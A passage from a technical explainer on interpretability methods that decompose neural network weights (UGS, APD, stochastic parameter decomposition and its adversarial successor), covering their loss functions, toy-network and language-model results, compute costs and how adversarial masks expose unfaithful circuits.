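Sampling one mask at a time would still take a separate set of runs for each part. UGS samples many masks at once, which introduces a bias. If m₁ and m₂ are both uniform in the two-part network, the average slope gives an effect of 1/3 instead of 1/2, because part 2 is now usually partly present instead of fully present or fully absent.

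Li and Janson limit this bias by keeping most masks at 0 or 1. Each edge has a learned probability θ of belonging to the circuit. Its mask is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 with probability θ(1 − θ), and is otherwise set to 0 or 1. At θ = 0.5, a quarter of the draws are uniform, while at θ = 0.9, 9% are uniform, 85.5% leave the edge intact and 5.5% remove it. Only the uniform draws contribute to the edge's gradient. Training raises θ if keeping the edge lowers the loss by more than a fixed penalty per edge. Nearly all the probabilities end up close to 0 or 1.

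Two problems ruled out simpler methods. Optimising the masks directly tends to leave them at intermediate values, which don't settle whether an edge belongs in the circuit. Comparing the losses of runs with and without an edge gave poor estimates, because most of the variation came from the other edges in each random subset.

On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, UGS found a circuit of 385 edges whose output had a KL divergence of 0.22 from the full model's. The smallest ACDC circuit with a similar divergence had about twice as many edges. UGS also did better than edge attribution patching and an older mask-learning method at every circuit size on both tasks in the paper. Its later MIB results, described above, were more mixed.

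### The problem with ranking components by gradients

UGS tests edges that the model's architecture already defines, but a single step of a network's algorithm can span several neurons, attention heads or layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which looks for the network's parts by splitting up the weights themselves. APD writes the full list of weights θ as a sum of components P₁, P₂ and so on, each as long as θ, and trains them so that only a few are necessary on any one input.

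To train them, APD has to know which components matter on each input. It does this in an attribution step, which gives component c the score

A_c(x) = √[ (1/d) Σₒ ( Σⱼ (∂fₒ/∂θⱼ) P_c,ⱼ )² ]

Here fₒ is one of the network's d outputs and j runs over the weights. The inner sum is the first-order Taylor estimate of how much output o falls when component c is removed, and the score is the root mean square of these estimates over all outputs. Computing it takes one backward pass per output, or about 50,000 passes for GPT-2's vocabulary.

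APD then keeps the k components with the highest scores, runs the network on their sum alone and trains that sum to reproduce the original output. In practice it applies the cutoff across a batch of inputs, so k is an average per input. A second loss trains the components to add up to the original weights, and a third penalises components that span many ranks or layers.

APD differentiates the outputs rather than a distance from them, so its scores aren't automatically zero at the intact weights. But saturation can still make them misleading. In the two-part network, the output is flat around the intact point, so both parts score 0. A third part with even a tiny slope would outrank them, and with k = 1, APD would discard both and lose the output they supply. It would then train the wrong component to make up for the missing output. Bushnaq and colleagues, who developed SPD as the successor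 to APD, argue that systematic errors of this kind bias the gradients throughout training.

The choice of k also caused problems. One test network had 100 input features, each active 1% of the time, so the average input had one active feature. Setting k = 1 therefore seemed natural, but some components then took on the computations of two features. Braun and colleagues used 1.28 instead, which spread the computation for some features over several components. Nobody would know the right k for a real network in advance.

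They had already written down a stricter test, the requirement described earlier that unused parts be removable in any combination. A meaningless decomposition can pass the top-k test. Suppose every component but one is a separate expert network that does one task well and is unrelated to the original network. The remaining component is the original weights minus all the experts' weights. The components then add up to the original weights, and one expert suffices on each input, but they reveal nothing about how the original network works.

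Checking every combination of components is impossible, so APD relied on gradients. After training, Braun and colleagues ablated a random half of the components 10,000 times for one input, and the output barely changed as long as the relevant component stayed in. SPD includes a similar random test in its training loss, as suggested by Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote the APD paper.

### The SPD algorithm

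Each training step goes as follows:

1. Write every weight matrix W as a sum of C rank-one subcomponents, U_cV_cᵀ. These start out random, and a faithfulness loss, the mean squared difference between W and the sum, pulls them towards the original weights.
2. Run the intact network on a batch of inputs. Record its outputs and the activations a that enter each matrix.
3. For each subcomponent, compute the inner activation V_cᵀa, which is a single number. A very small neural network turns it into the causal importance g, between 0 and 1.
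4. Draw a random number r between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent on every input, and set the mask to m = g + (1 − g)r.
5. Replace each matrix with Σ m_cU_cV_cᵀ, run the network again and measure the reconstruction loss D. Then do the same with only one matrix masked at a time.
6. Add up the losses and use the gradient to update the subcomponents and the small networks.

The total loss is

faithfulness + β₁ · D(all matrices masked) + β₂ · average D(one matrix masked) + β₃ · Σ gᵖ

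The mask is drawn uniformly between g and 1. If g = 1, the subcomponent always stays intact. If g = 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, and a mask of 0 sets the subcomponent's weights to zero. If g = 0.95, SPD may weaken the subcomponent by up to 5%. The last term, the importance penalty, adds to the loss for every g above 0. Without it, the small networks could make D perfect by setting every g to 1.

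The method allows S random mask settings per input at each step, but Bushnaq and colleagues found S = 1 sufficient. Although a single setting covers very little of the space of possible masks, the subcomponents are trained under many settings over tens of thousands of steps, and the small networks generalize from each input to similar ones.

Rank-one subcomponents take much less memory than full-size components. The test network with 100 features has two 50-by-1,000 matrices. The 130 components that APD used there would contain 13 million numbers at full size, while 100 rank-one subcomponents per matrix contain 210,000. A matrix can also have more subcomponents than its rank, which is necessary when a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions. However, a computation that has higher rank or spans several layers is split into several subcomponents, which someone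 has to group afterwards.

### Why the masks are random

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) gives two reasons for drawing each mask at random instead of using the simpler scheme of setting it to g. First, a subcomponent with a mask of exactly 0 contributes nothing to the output, so its weights would get no gradient from the reconstruction loss and could never recover from a mistake. Random masks switch the subcomponent on part of the time. Second, random masks make g a lower limit on the mask, since the output has to stay the same for any value above g.

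The small networks would also get no gradient when g is stuck at 0, because a function that clips g to the range from 0 to 1 is flat outside that range. SPD therefore gives the clipping function a slope of 0.01 below 0. This makes some masks slightly negative, which is harmless if the subcomponent is irrelevant.

Random masks also stop the small networks from doing part of the computation. Suppose a matrix leaves two-dimensional inputs unchanged, and the inputs are five unit vectors u₁ to u₅ pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. A correct decomposition has two rank-one pieces, both necessary on every input. A misleading decomposition has a piece uᵢuᵢᵀ for each corner, and only one piece has to be active on each input because uᵢuᵢᵀ alone returns uᵢ when the input is uᵢ.

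The five pieces add up to 2.5 times the original matrix. To satisfy the faithfulness loss, the decomposition adds filler pieces that sum to −1.5 times the matrix and gives them g = 0 on every input. If each mask equalled g, this arrangement would reconstruct the output perfectly and incur half the importance penalty, but only because the small networks selected the right piece. With random masks, the filler can be on while the other four corner pieces are off. The output is then −0.5uᵢ instead of uᵢ, and the high loss rules out the arrangement.

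### The learning signal

Fix all masks but one and write D(m) for the reconstruction loss as that mask varies. Since m is uniform between g and 1, the expected loss is the average of D over that stretch of the path:

J(g) = (1/(1 − g)) ∫ D(m) dm, from m = g to m = 1

Differentiating gives

dJ/dg = [ (mean of D between g and 1) − D(g) ] / (1 − g)

At g = 0, where SPD may ablate the part completely, this becomes

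dJ/dg = ∫₀¹ D(m) dm − D(0)

So the signal is the mean loss along the path minus the loss at full ablation. If full ablation does more harm than the average point on the path, the derivative is negative and gradient descent raises g. Integration by parts puts the same quantity in terms of slopes:

dJ/dg = ∫₀¹ (1 − m) D′(m) dm

This is a path-integrated gradient that gives the most weight to the ablated end and none to the intact end, the only point a Taylor estimate uses. A training step with S = 1 estimates the integral from one random point.

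The table compares four loss curves with the same ablation effect. The last column is the size of the upward pull on g at g = 0, before the importance penalty.

| Loss curve D(m) | Ablation effect | First-order Taylor estimate | Upward pull on g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − m | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1 − m)² | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0 down to m = 0.5, then (1 − 2m)² | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 10(1 − m) down to m = 0.9, then 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.05 |

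The pull is strongest for curves with a long plateau near the intact network, where Taylor estimates fail. It is weakest when a slight weakening causes all the damage, because raising g a little from 0 hardly helps. Even in that case the pull is positive, and it grows as g rises. The GPT-2 latents whose weakening changed the output almost as much as their removal roughly fit this case.

The signal can also have the wrong sign. If D is 4m(1 − m), which is 0 at both ends of the path and positive in between, the derivative at g = 0 is +0.67. Gradient descent then keeps g at 0 even though partial ablations do harm. Raising g all the way to 1 would remove the loss, but a small increase from 0 adds to it. Training can still escape by changing the subcomponents themselves.

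### What causal importance measures

The pull on g depends on the size of the effect, but the value at which g settles mostly doesn't. Suppose that D(m) = Δ(1 − m)², where Δ is the ablation effect. The expected loss is then Δ(1 − g)²/3. With a penalty exponent of p = 1, the pull on g balances the penalty at

g = 1 − 3β₃/(2Δ)

or at 0 if this is negative. With β₃ = 0.003, a coefficient that Bushnaq and colleagues used for one toy network, and ignoring the loss for one matrix at a time, the result is:

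| Ablation effect Δ | Causal importance g |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9955 |
| 0.1 | 0.955 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 |
| 0.004 | 0 |

Increasing the effect tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, changes g by only 0.04, while near the threshold, increasing it from 0.004 to 0.01 raises g from 0 to 0.55. SPD therefore shows whether ablating a subcomponent on an input would do noticeable harm, but not how much. What counts as noticeable depends on β₃. The amount of harm can be measured by removing the subcomponent and running the network once more.

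A high g doesn't guarantee that removing the subcomponent alone would change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a network may compensate for the loss of one part, as in the self-repair experiments described earlier. The subcomponent can then be causally important in SPD's sense although the output doesn't depend on it in the usual counterfactual sense.

### The two-part example

Suppose both parts start with g = 0. Their masks are then independent and uniform, and the expected reconstruction loss is 1/12 (about 0.083). The derivative of this loss with respect to each g is −0.25, so gradient descent increases both. SPD thus detects a joint effect that Taylor estimates and ablating one part at a time both miss.

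Perfect reconstruction requires the output min(1, m₁ + m₂) to be 1 for every permitted pair of masks. The lowest permitted masks are g₁ and g₂, so the condition is

g₁ + g₂ ≥ 1

Many pairs satisfy it, and the importance penalty g₁ᵖ + g₂ᵖ decides between them:

| Importances (g₁, g₂) | Penalty, p = 2 | Penalty, p = 1 | Penalty, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.52 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

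With exponent 2, the even split has the lowest penalty. SPD would then indicate that either part can lose half its strength, which is true but doesn't show that one of them could be removed entirely. With exponent 0.4, the penalty is lowest when one part is kept and the other is marked as unnecessary. Which part is kept is arbitrary, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same penalty. With exponent 1, all pairs that add up to 1 have the same penalty.

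Bushnaq and colleagues used p = 2 in most of their experiments and argue that exponents above 1 still give sparse results. If SPD split one important subcomponent into two halves, both would need an importance near 1, so splitting would raise the penalty. This argument holds when the output needs both halves, but it doesn't cover redundant parts, where either can replace the other.

Exponents below 1 have a different drawback. They make the penalty very steep near g = 0, so it can keep both importances there even when raising them would reduce the reconstruction loss. A run could then stay at (0, 0), although (1, 0) has a lower total loss when β₃ is small.

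In training, the sum g₁ + g₂ also tends to settle a little below 1. With p = 2, β₃ = 0.003 and β₁ = 1, the combined penalty and reconstruction loss from masking both parts is lowest near g₁ = g₂ = 0.43. The permitted masks can then lower the output to 0.86, but random draws seldom put both masks near their minimum at once. The adversarial masks of SPD's successor address this weakness.

### Results on toy networks

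Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they knew or could predict. The simplest compresses five input features into two dimensions, then reconstructs them. Each feature uses one column of the weight matrix, so the correct decomposition has one subcomponent per column. A larger version compresses 40 features into ten dimensions.

The table compares SPD with the results Braun and colleagues reported for APD. Direction match is the average cosine similarity between each true column and the closest learned column, and length ratio is the learned column's length divided by the true column's. Both should be 1.

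| Network | Direction match, APD | Direction match, SPD | Length ratio, APD | Length ratio, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | – | 1.000 | – | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | – | 1.000 | – | 1.031 |

APD already found the directions almost perfectly, so SPD's improvement is in the lengths, which APD made 7% to 11% too short. APD's penalty on complicated components also penalises the size of their weights, whereas SPD penalises only g, so its penalty doesn't shrink the subcomponents.

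The networks in the last two rows have an extra matrix in the middle that leaves its input unchanged, as in the pentagon example. APD failed on this case. In the five-feature version, SPD had 20 subcomponents available for the extra matrix but used only two, the fewest that can sum to it. The other 18 shrank to almost nothing.

A harder test used the network with 100 features and 50 neurons. It approximates x + ReLU(x) for every feature, so it has to share neurons between features. SPD split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per feature, and each subcomponent used the same neurons as the original network did for that feature.

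The two methods gave different results for the matrix leading out of the neurons. APD found about 100 components, one per feature. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were active together on every input, which suggests a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think that SPD is right and that APD's result came from a poor choice of k. But they weren't sure beforehand which result to expect, so this matrix is weaker evidence than the matrices with a known answer.

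SPD also decomposed versions of this network with the neurons spread over two and three layers, while APD struggled with more than two layers. In the two-layer version, the subcomponents' contributions were slightly too large, and Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain why.

These comparisons favour SPD as a whole, but they don't isolate the benefit of random masks. SPD also uses rank-one pieces, replaces the fixed k with learned importances, lets gradients reach every piece and drops the penalty on complicated components. Bushnaq and colleagues credit several of these changes for its greater robustness, but they report no experiment that tests each change separately. Better gradient scores, such as the integrated gradients that Braun and colleagues proposed as a remedy, might therefore have closed part of the gap.

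### Sensitivity to settings

SPD removes the need to choose k but still requires a choice of β₃. When Bushnaq and colleagues set β₃ too low in the 100-feature network, a single feature activated many subcomponents. When they set it too high, the importances fell far below 1, the reconstruction loss rose, and the output matrix split into roughly one piece per feature. This split resembles APD's decomposition of the same matrix, so the disagreement between the two methods depends partly on β₃.

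The values they chose range from 0.003 for the smallest network to 0.000005 for the three-layer one, a factor of 600, although the exponent and the type of network also varied. No single value works everywhere because β₃ in the formula for g above has to be small compared with the effects that matter, and effects on the loss differ in scale from network to network. If there were no noise or rounding, and unused mechanisms had no influence at all, any value above 0 would work. In real networks, unused mechanisms usually interfere slightly with the output, and a very small β₃ would make SPD treat that interference as important.

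"Stochastic Parameter Decomposition" suggests several checks for networks whose mechanisms are unknown. At least some importances should reach 1 on most inputs, and if none do, β₃ is probably too high. Another check is to insert an identity matrix and see whether SPD recovers it as one component. The results for the two- and three-layer networks varied with the random seed, so a single run is not enough to trust a decomposition.

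### From toy networks to transformers

Christensen and Smith adapted SPD to transformers. The original small networks compute a subcomponent's importance g from its own inner activation, so two occurrences of the same word can get the same importance even if only one matters for the answer. Their version adds a small attention layer that brings in information from other positions, which takes more computation.

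They also added a loss with r = 0, which sets every mask to exactly g, so every subcomponent is as weak as its importance permits. This loss is less noisy than the random loss and helps training converge, but on its own it would reopen the loophole in the pentagon example.

The first test was a two-layer transformer that had to find an earlier occurrence of a marker token and copy the token after it. SPD recovered the expected two steps. Five of the six attention matrices needed only one subcomponent each, and the sixth, which carries the identity of one of 128 tokens, needed 11. The reconstruction loss with masks set to g was 0.0001, but the first layer's attention pattern differed from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second layer. Much of this difference may be harmless because only a few positions affect the answer, but it shows that a decomposition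 can match the original model's output without matching its intermediate steps.

The second test decomposed GPT-2 small into 96 active subcomponents using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. Suppressing the directions of one or two of these subcomponents in the original model made the correct sport much less likely for the corresponding athlete and had little effect on other facts. However, most of the model is unused with so little data, and the decomposition can add new computations to the unused weights. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by masking a random subset of layers at each step, so that no subcomponent could rely on the others being masked in the same way.

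These demonstrations cover only a narrow task and two sentences. Bushnaq and colleagues used SPD's adversarial successor to decompose a language model with 67 million parameters, the first full language model decomposed by a method of this family.

### Computational cost

Each training step on a network with L weight matrices takes one intact forward pass and S(1 + L) masked ones, with S passes masking all the matrices together and S more masking each matrix alone. The masked passes also need backward passes. With S = 1, the one-layer network takes three masked passes per step because it has two matrices. GPT-2 small has 72 matrices if the query, key and value matrices are counted separately, so it would take 73.

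Each masked pass also takes more computation than an ordinary one. Every input has its own masks, so the computer can't build one ablated matrix for the whole batch. Instead, it multiplies the activations by the V vectors, applies the masks and multiplies the result by the U vectors. For a 50-by-1,000 matrix with 100 subcomponents, this takes about 105,000 multiplications, compared with 50,000 for an ordinary pass.

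Bushnaq and colleagues included passes that mask one matrix at a time because the loss with everything masked is noisy. If the subcomponents add up to the original weights, masking one matrix is a special case of masking all of them, with r = 1 everywhere else. The extra loss should therefore leave the best solution roughly unchanged and mainly speed up learning. But it can't detect redundancy between matrices. If the two parts of the example were in different matrices, one would always be intact and this loss would always be 0. Only the pass with everything masked would show that they can't both be removed. Masking a random subset of layers, as Christensen and Smith did, can detect such pairs with one pass per sample instead of L.

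SPD needs many forward passes even for toy networks. The two-layer version of the 100-feature network has four matrices and about 100,000 weights. SPD trained on it for 50,000 steps with 2,048 inputs each, a total of 512 million masked forward passes of a single input. With 400 subcomponents in each matrix, the same number of passes would be enough to ablate each subcomponent individually on 320,000 inputs.

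Direct measurement, however, requires the parts to be defined already, and SPD uses most of its computation to find them. After training, computing the importances for a new input takes only one forward pass through the intact model and one through the small networks.

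## Ablations that random masks miss

SPD's definition of an unnecessary subcomponent requires the output to be preserved under every permitted combination of masks, but its training minimises only the average loss over random combinations. A combination that destroys the output can be so rare that it hardly changes the average.

### Mean and worst-case loss

When both parts of the two-part network have a causal importance of 0, the mean loss is 1/12, as calculated earlier, but the worst-case loss is 1, which occurs when both masks are 0. The gap between the mean and the worst case grows quickly as more parts can replace one another.

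Take n interchangeable parts with the output

f = min(1, m₁ + … + mₙ)

and the same loss, D = (f − 1)². Any single part at full strength can supply the whole output. If s is the sum of the masks, the loss is (1 − s)² when s is below 1 and zero otherwise.

The n random masks are the coordinates of a random point in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. For s up to 1, the points whose coordinates add up to at most s fill a corner of the cube with volume sⁿ/n!. With two masks, for example, this corner is a triangle of area s²/2. The volume is the probability that the sum is at most s, and its derivative, sⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!, is the probability density of s. The mean loss is therefore

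E[D] = ∫₀¹ (1 − s)² · sⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)! ds

Integrating by parts twice gives ∫₀¹ (1 − s)² sⁿ⁻¹ ds = 2/[n(n + 1)(n + 2)], and dividing by (n − 1)! leaves

E[D] = 2/(n + 2)!

The same volume formula gives the chance that a random draw does any harm, 1/n!, and the chance that it does serious harm.

| Parts | Mean loss | Chance of any loss | Chance of a loss above 0.5 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
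| 2 | 0.083 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 23 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 240 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0004 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 56,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.000000004 | 1 in 3.6 million | 1 in 780 billion | 1 |

With five parts, the importance penalty can outweigh the mean loss. Keeping one part fully intact (g = 1) would remove the mean loss of 0.0004 but add β₃ to the penalty, which is 0.003 in the earlier examples. The total is therefore lower when all five parts have g = 0. The decomposition would then mark all five as unnecessary, although removing them together destroys the output. If training minimised the worst loss instead, leaving all five at 0 would add 1 to the total, far more than the penalty for keeping one.

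Minimising the worst permitted loss also gives more accurate importances. For the two-part network with p = 2, random masks left g₁ and g₂ near 0.43, so permitted masks could lower the output to 0.86. The worst permitted loss is (1 − g₁ − g₂)², and minimising it with the same penalty gives g₁ = g₂ = 0.499, which keeps the output above 0.99.

### How VPD searches for damaging masks

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in 2026 as the successor to SPD, adds a search for harmful masks. It keeps SPD's formula m = g + (1 − g)r, but alongside the random values of r it uses a second set chosen by optimization:

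1. Run the masked model and measure the reconstruction loss D.
2. Backpropagate to find the slope of D with respect to every r, which is (1 − g) · ∂D/∂m.
3. Move each r a small step in the direction that raises D.
4. Clip r to the range from 0 to 1, which keeps each mask between g and 1.
5. Repeat, then update the subcomponents and importances to lower D under the resulting masks.

This procedure is called projected gradient ascent. It relies on local slopes, so it can fail in flat regions, as Taylor estimates do. A search started at the intact model would never move, because the gradient of D is zero there. In the five-part network, the slope is also zero at 119 of 120 random starting points. Real networks are seldom exactly flat, but the search still gives only a lower bound on the worst loss, so a damaging mask may exist even if the search finds none.

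Starting a new search on every training batch would take too many steps, so VPD keeps the values of r from one batch to the next and updates them three times per batch. Its optimizer typically moves r by about 0.01 per update, so crossing the whole range takes roughly 30 batches. A damaging combination can build up over that time, whereas a random draw is used for only one step.

With persistent masks, the search could get stuck at a local maximum, and the model would then learn to withstand only those masks. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues start with fresh mask values on every batch and take more steps.

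The evaluation masks are also shared across the batch, so a combination scores highly only if it does harm on many inputs at once. In training, each place in the batch and each token position has its own r, but the text in those places changes at every step, which makes it harder to tune a mask to one input. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this scheme as efficient rather than principled.

Random masks still account for half of the reconstruction loss. They keep training from stalling early on and from prioritising the worst ablations over ordinary ones. Both the random and the adversarial losses mask a random subset of the weight matrices, instead of using a separate pass for each matrix as SPD does.

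VPD also closes a gap in SPD. If the subcomponents don't quite add up to an original matrix, the remainder could contain useful computation. VPD treats the remainder as an extra component with g = 0, so the search can remove it too, and removing any useful computation raises the loss.

Another change removes the slightly negative masks that SPD permitted, which Bushnaq and colleagues found made training unstable. Without them, most of the spurious splitting that SPD showed when β₃ was too high disappears. That splitting was therefore largely a side effect of the clipping function, not only of the penalty.

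### Results on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of these had an importance above 0 at a given token position. The other 98% should be removable at that position in any combination.

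The table gives the cross-entropy, the model's average loss per token, under several kinds of mask. The masked versions leave out the remainder.

| Masks | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents at 1 | 2.72 |
| Random, between g and 1 | 2.84 |
| 1 where g is above 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 |
| Equal to g | 2.99 |

The increases matter even though they look small, because late in training a language model needs a lot of computation for small improvements. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.84 after 27% of its training computation, and 2.99 after 9%.

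Bushnaq and colleagues adversarially optimised one shared set of masks on a batch of 128 sequences and measured the KL divergence from the intact model. These masks did far more damage than random ones.

| Steps of gradient ascent | Divergence from the intact model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For scale, Bushnaq and colleagues report that setting all the weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67.2. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. The masked model is therefore much worse than random guessing after 160 steps, though after 20 steps it still produces text that makes some sense.

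The persistent adversarial masks used in training are weaker than fresh ones. At the end of training, the divergence was 0.24 under random masks, 0.57 under persistent adversarial masks, and 0.93 in an evaluation with fresh adversarial masks. The first two figures come from masking only some of the matrices at a time, which partly explains why they are lower.

To isolate the effect of the search, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second decomposition without the adversarial loss but otherwise identical. They plotted cross-entropy for both against r, which runs from 1, where every subcomponent is intact, to 0, where each is as weak as its importance permits. Adversarial training improved the loss most at small r, so it helps with ordinary near-complete removal as well as with masks found by a search. However, the curve covers only one line through the space of masks, so it can look good even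 when other masks damage the model. In the decomposition trained without the adversarial loss, a search could find masks that made the model worse than random guessing.

This control experiment changes only one thing, so it is better evidence for adversarial masks than the comparison of SPD with its predecessor was for random masks. But it covers only one small model.

### Training cost

VPD trained for 400,000 steps on batches of 64 sequences of 512 tokens each, or 13.1 billion tokens in total. This is a quarter of the 52 billion used to train the language model. Each token goes through one intact pass, one randomly masked pass and three adversarial passes, and each masked pass also needs a backward pass. SPD's original scheme would have needed 25 masked passes per step for the 24 matrices, so dropping the separate pass for each matrix saves more passes than the adversarial search adds.

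The network that predicts causal importance takes more computation than the language model it is applied to. SPD used very small networks that each took input from one subcomponent. VPD uses an eight-layer transformer whose input is the activations entering all 24 matrices at every position in the sequence. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training this network took about twice as much computation as training the language model. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that larger models will need larger importance networks, and deeper ones may need more steps of gradient ascent.

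### A circuit that fails under adversarial masks

The difference between random and adversarial masks also matters for finding circuits. On the prompt "The princess lost", the intact model gives the next word "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the subcomponents behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the decomposition fixed and learned new importances for this one word, using different kinds of mask. The table gives the probability of "her" when each resulting circuit is tested.

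| Masks used to find the circuit | Subcomponents kept | Tested with masks equal to g | Tested with random masks | Tested with adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to g | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | – | – | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit is easy to interpret. Four subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and two respond to the verb by favouring a pronoun. Keeping only these six also gives the right answer on "The lady lost". But four steps of gradient ascent on the other subcomponents reduce the probability of "her" to almost nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six are sufficient for the prediction but don't suppress other pathways in the model that favour different words.

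Random masks did not reveal this, since the circuit scored 0.969 under them. That is well above the intact model's 0.586, which is itself a sign of a problem. The search selected circuits for a high probability of "her" instead of agreement with the model, so leaving out whatever made the model less certain could raise a circuit's score. The 150-part circuit also scores above the intact model under random masks and below it under adversarial ones, so it too is incomplete. A second prompt, "The prince lost", gave similar results.

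Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects much of the research on circuits, which seldom tests worst-case masks. Two prompts in a small model can't show how common the problem is, but other tests also cast doubt on published circuits. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the worst inputs instead of the worst masks. It tested three known circuits, and the ones for indirect object identification and docstrings behaved unlike the full model even on ordinary inputs from their own tasks. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* presents evidence of a similar failure in transformers trained to have mostly zero weights, whose pruned circuits are unusually easy to read.

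### Why every combination should be harmless

A simpler test would remove all the supposedly unnecessary parts together and check the output once, but it can miss parts that cancel each other. If one part adds 1 to the output and another subtracts 1, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues count both as causally important. Random masks easily detect the pair, giving a mean squared loss of 1/6.

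Their main argument is a counterexample in which the decomposition is a lookup table, with one invented component for every training example. It is an extreme version of the earlier decomposition into unrelated expert networks. Each component has an importance of 1 on its own example and 0 on all others, and a remainder with an importance of 0 again makes the sum correct. This decomposition reproduces every training output perfectly but would fail on new examples.

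Suppose the whole network is a single weight of 2, and there are 100 training examples with one invented component for each. Each invented component is also 2, so the remainder is 2 − 200 = −198. With masks equal to the importances, the weight is 2 on every example, which is correct. If the other 99 invented components are also on and the remainder is off, the weight is 200. Requiring every combination of masks to work rules out this decomposition.

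The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose one set of components explains the output on one input and a second set explains it on another. Any component only in the second set is unnecessary on the first input, so a permitted mask can leave it on there. The union of the two sets should therefore work on both inputs. Repeating this could, in principle, explain the whole network by combining explanations of single examples. With the lookup table, this process fails at the first step because the two invented components together give a weight of 4 instead of 2.

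The lookup table is a strong argument for testing combinations of ablations, but a weaker argument for searching for the worst combination. In the example with 100 components, random masks give the weight a standard deviation of about 57, so SPD would reject the decomposition too. Adversarial masks are necessary only when the damaging combinations are rare, as with the five interchangeable parts.

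The experiments on real decompositions have the same limitation. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the number in the main run, and the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, networks trained to imitate MLPs with a few active features at a time, used nearly all the extra features they were given, often by splitting old ones. VPD's stable count suggests that it is not becoming a lookup table. But Bushnaq and colleagues saw the same stability with SPD, so the benefit may come from varying the masks in any way.

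Varied masks also seem to stop a decomposition from depending on one pattern of ablation. When transcoders trained on the intact model's activations replaced all its MLPs, the best of them raised cross-entropy by 0.18 if each layer still received the intact model's activations. If each layer instead received the output of the earlier replacements, these transcoders raised it by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in both settings, so it was less accurate than the best transcoders in the setting they were trained for, but much more consistent.

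### How much robustness is enough

Complete robustness may be too strict a requirement. Networks can store more circuits than they have neurons (superposition), and the circuits not in use on an input still add a little interference to the output. These contributions normally almost cancel, but Bushnaq and colleagues point out that an unrestricted search could change the output greatly by removing every contribution with one sign and keeping the rest.

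For example, suppose that 10,000 unused subcomponents contribute to an output, half adding 0.001 each and half adding −0.001 each. Random masks typically change the output by about 0.03, for a mean squared loss of 0.0008. Removing only the 5,000 negative subcomponents changes it by 5, for a loss of 25. The subcomponents are therefore causally important by the strict definition, although the network hardly uses them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explores a similar idea for inputs, where interference that is small on ordinary data can become significant in the worst case.

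Bushnaq and colleagues' main answer is to share the masks across a batch. If the signs of the contributions vary randomly between inputs, a mask tuned to one input changes the output on the others by less than 0.1, so averaging over 128 inputs reduces the loss from 25 to about 0.2. A systematic fault would still give a loss of 25, for example if removing a set of supposedly unnecessary parts changed the output by 5 on every input.

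They argue that this matches how people would use a decomposition. Someone who wanted to erase a model's knowledge of biology would choose one mask and apply it to all inputs. That mask is unlikely to match the interference on an unrelated input, and if it did, it would harm the model's behaviour only on that input. A systematic fault, however, could harm the edited model's behaviour on many subjects.

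Bushnaq and colleagues also accept part of the objection. The unused circuits are slightly involved in the output, so an explanation that omits them is not completely faithful. They consider the omission worthwhile because it makes the explanation much shorter and matters only for very particular masks on very particular inputs. They propose that a decomposition is robust enough if the ablations researchers actually want to perform are unlikely to be damaging.

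That standard has no numerical threshold yet. It depends on the intended use, and nobody can list in advance all the ablations that future researchers will try. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know how much robustness combining explanations requires, or whether their own decomposition has enough.

The rise in divergence from 0.83 to 40.2 could reflect systematic faults, accumulated interference or both. Sharing the masks makes interference harder to exploit, but the search optimises tens of thousands of masks to fit only 128 sequences. The reported figures also come from the batch used to optimise the masks. Applying the masks to new text would help separate the explanations, because the high divergence should persist only to the extent that systematic faults cause it.

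Part of the damage may also come from masking subcomponents separately when they belong together. If two rank-one subcomponents form a single rank-two mechanism, the search can remove one and keep the other, which a shared mask would prevent. VPD groups subcomponents only after training, so its test is stricter than its own definition of a mechanism requires. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes substantial problems in practice.

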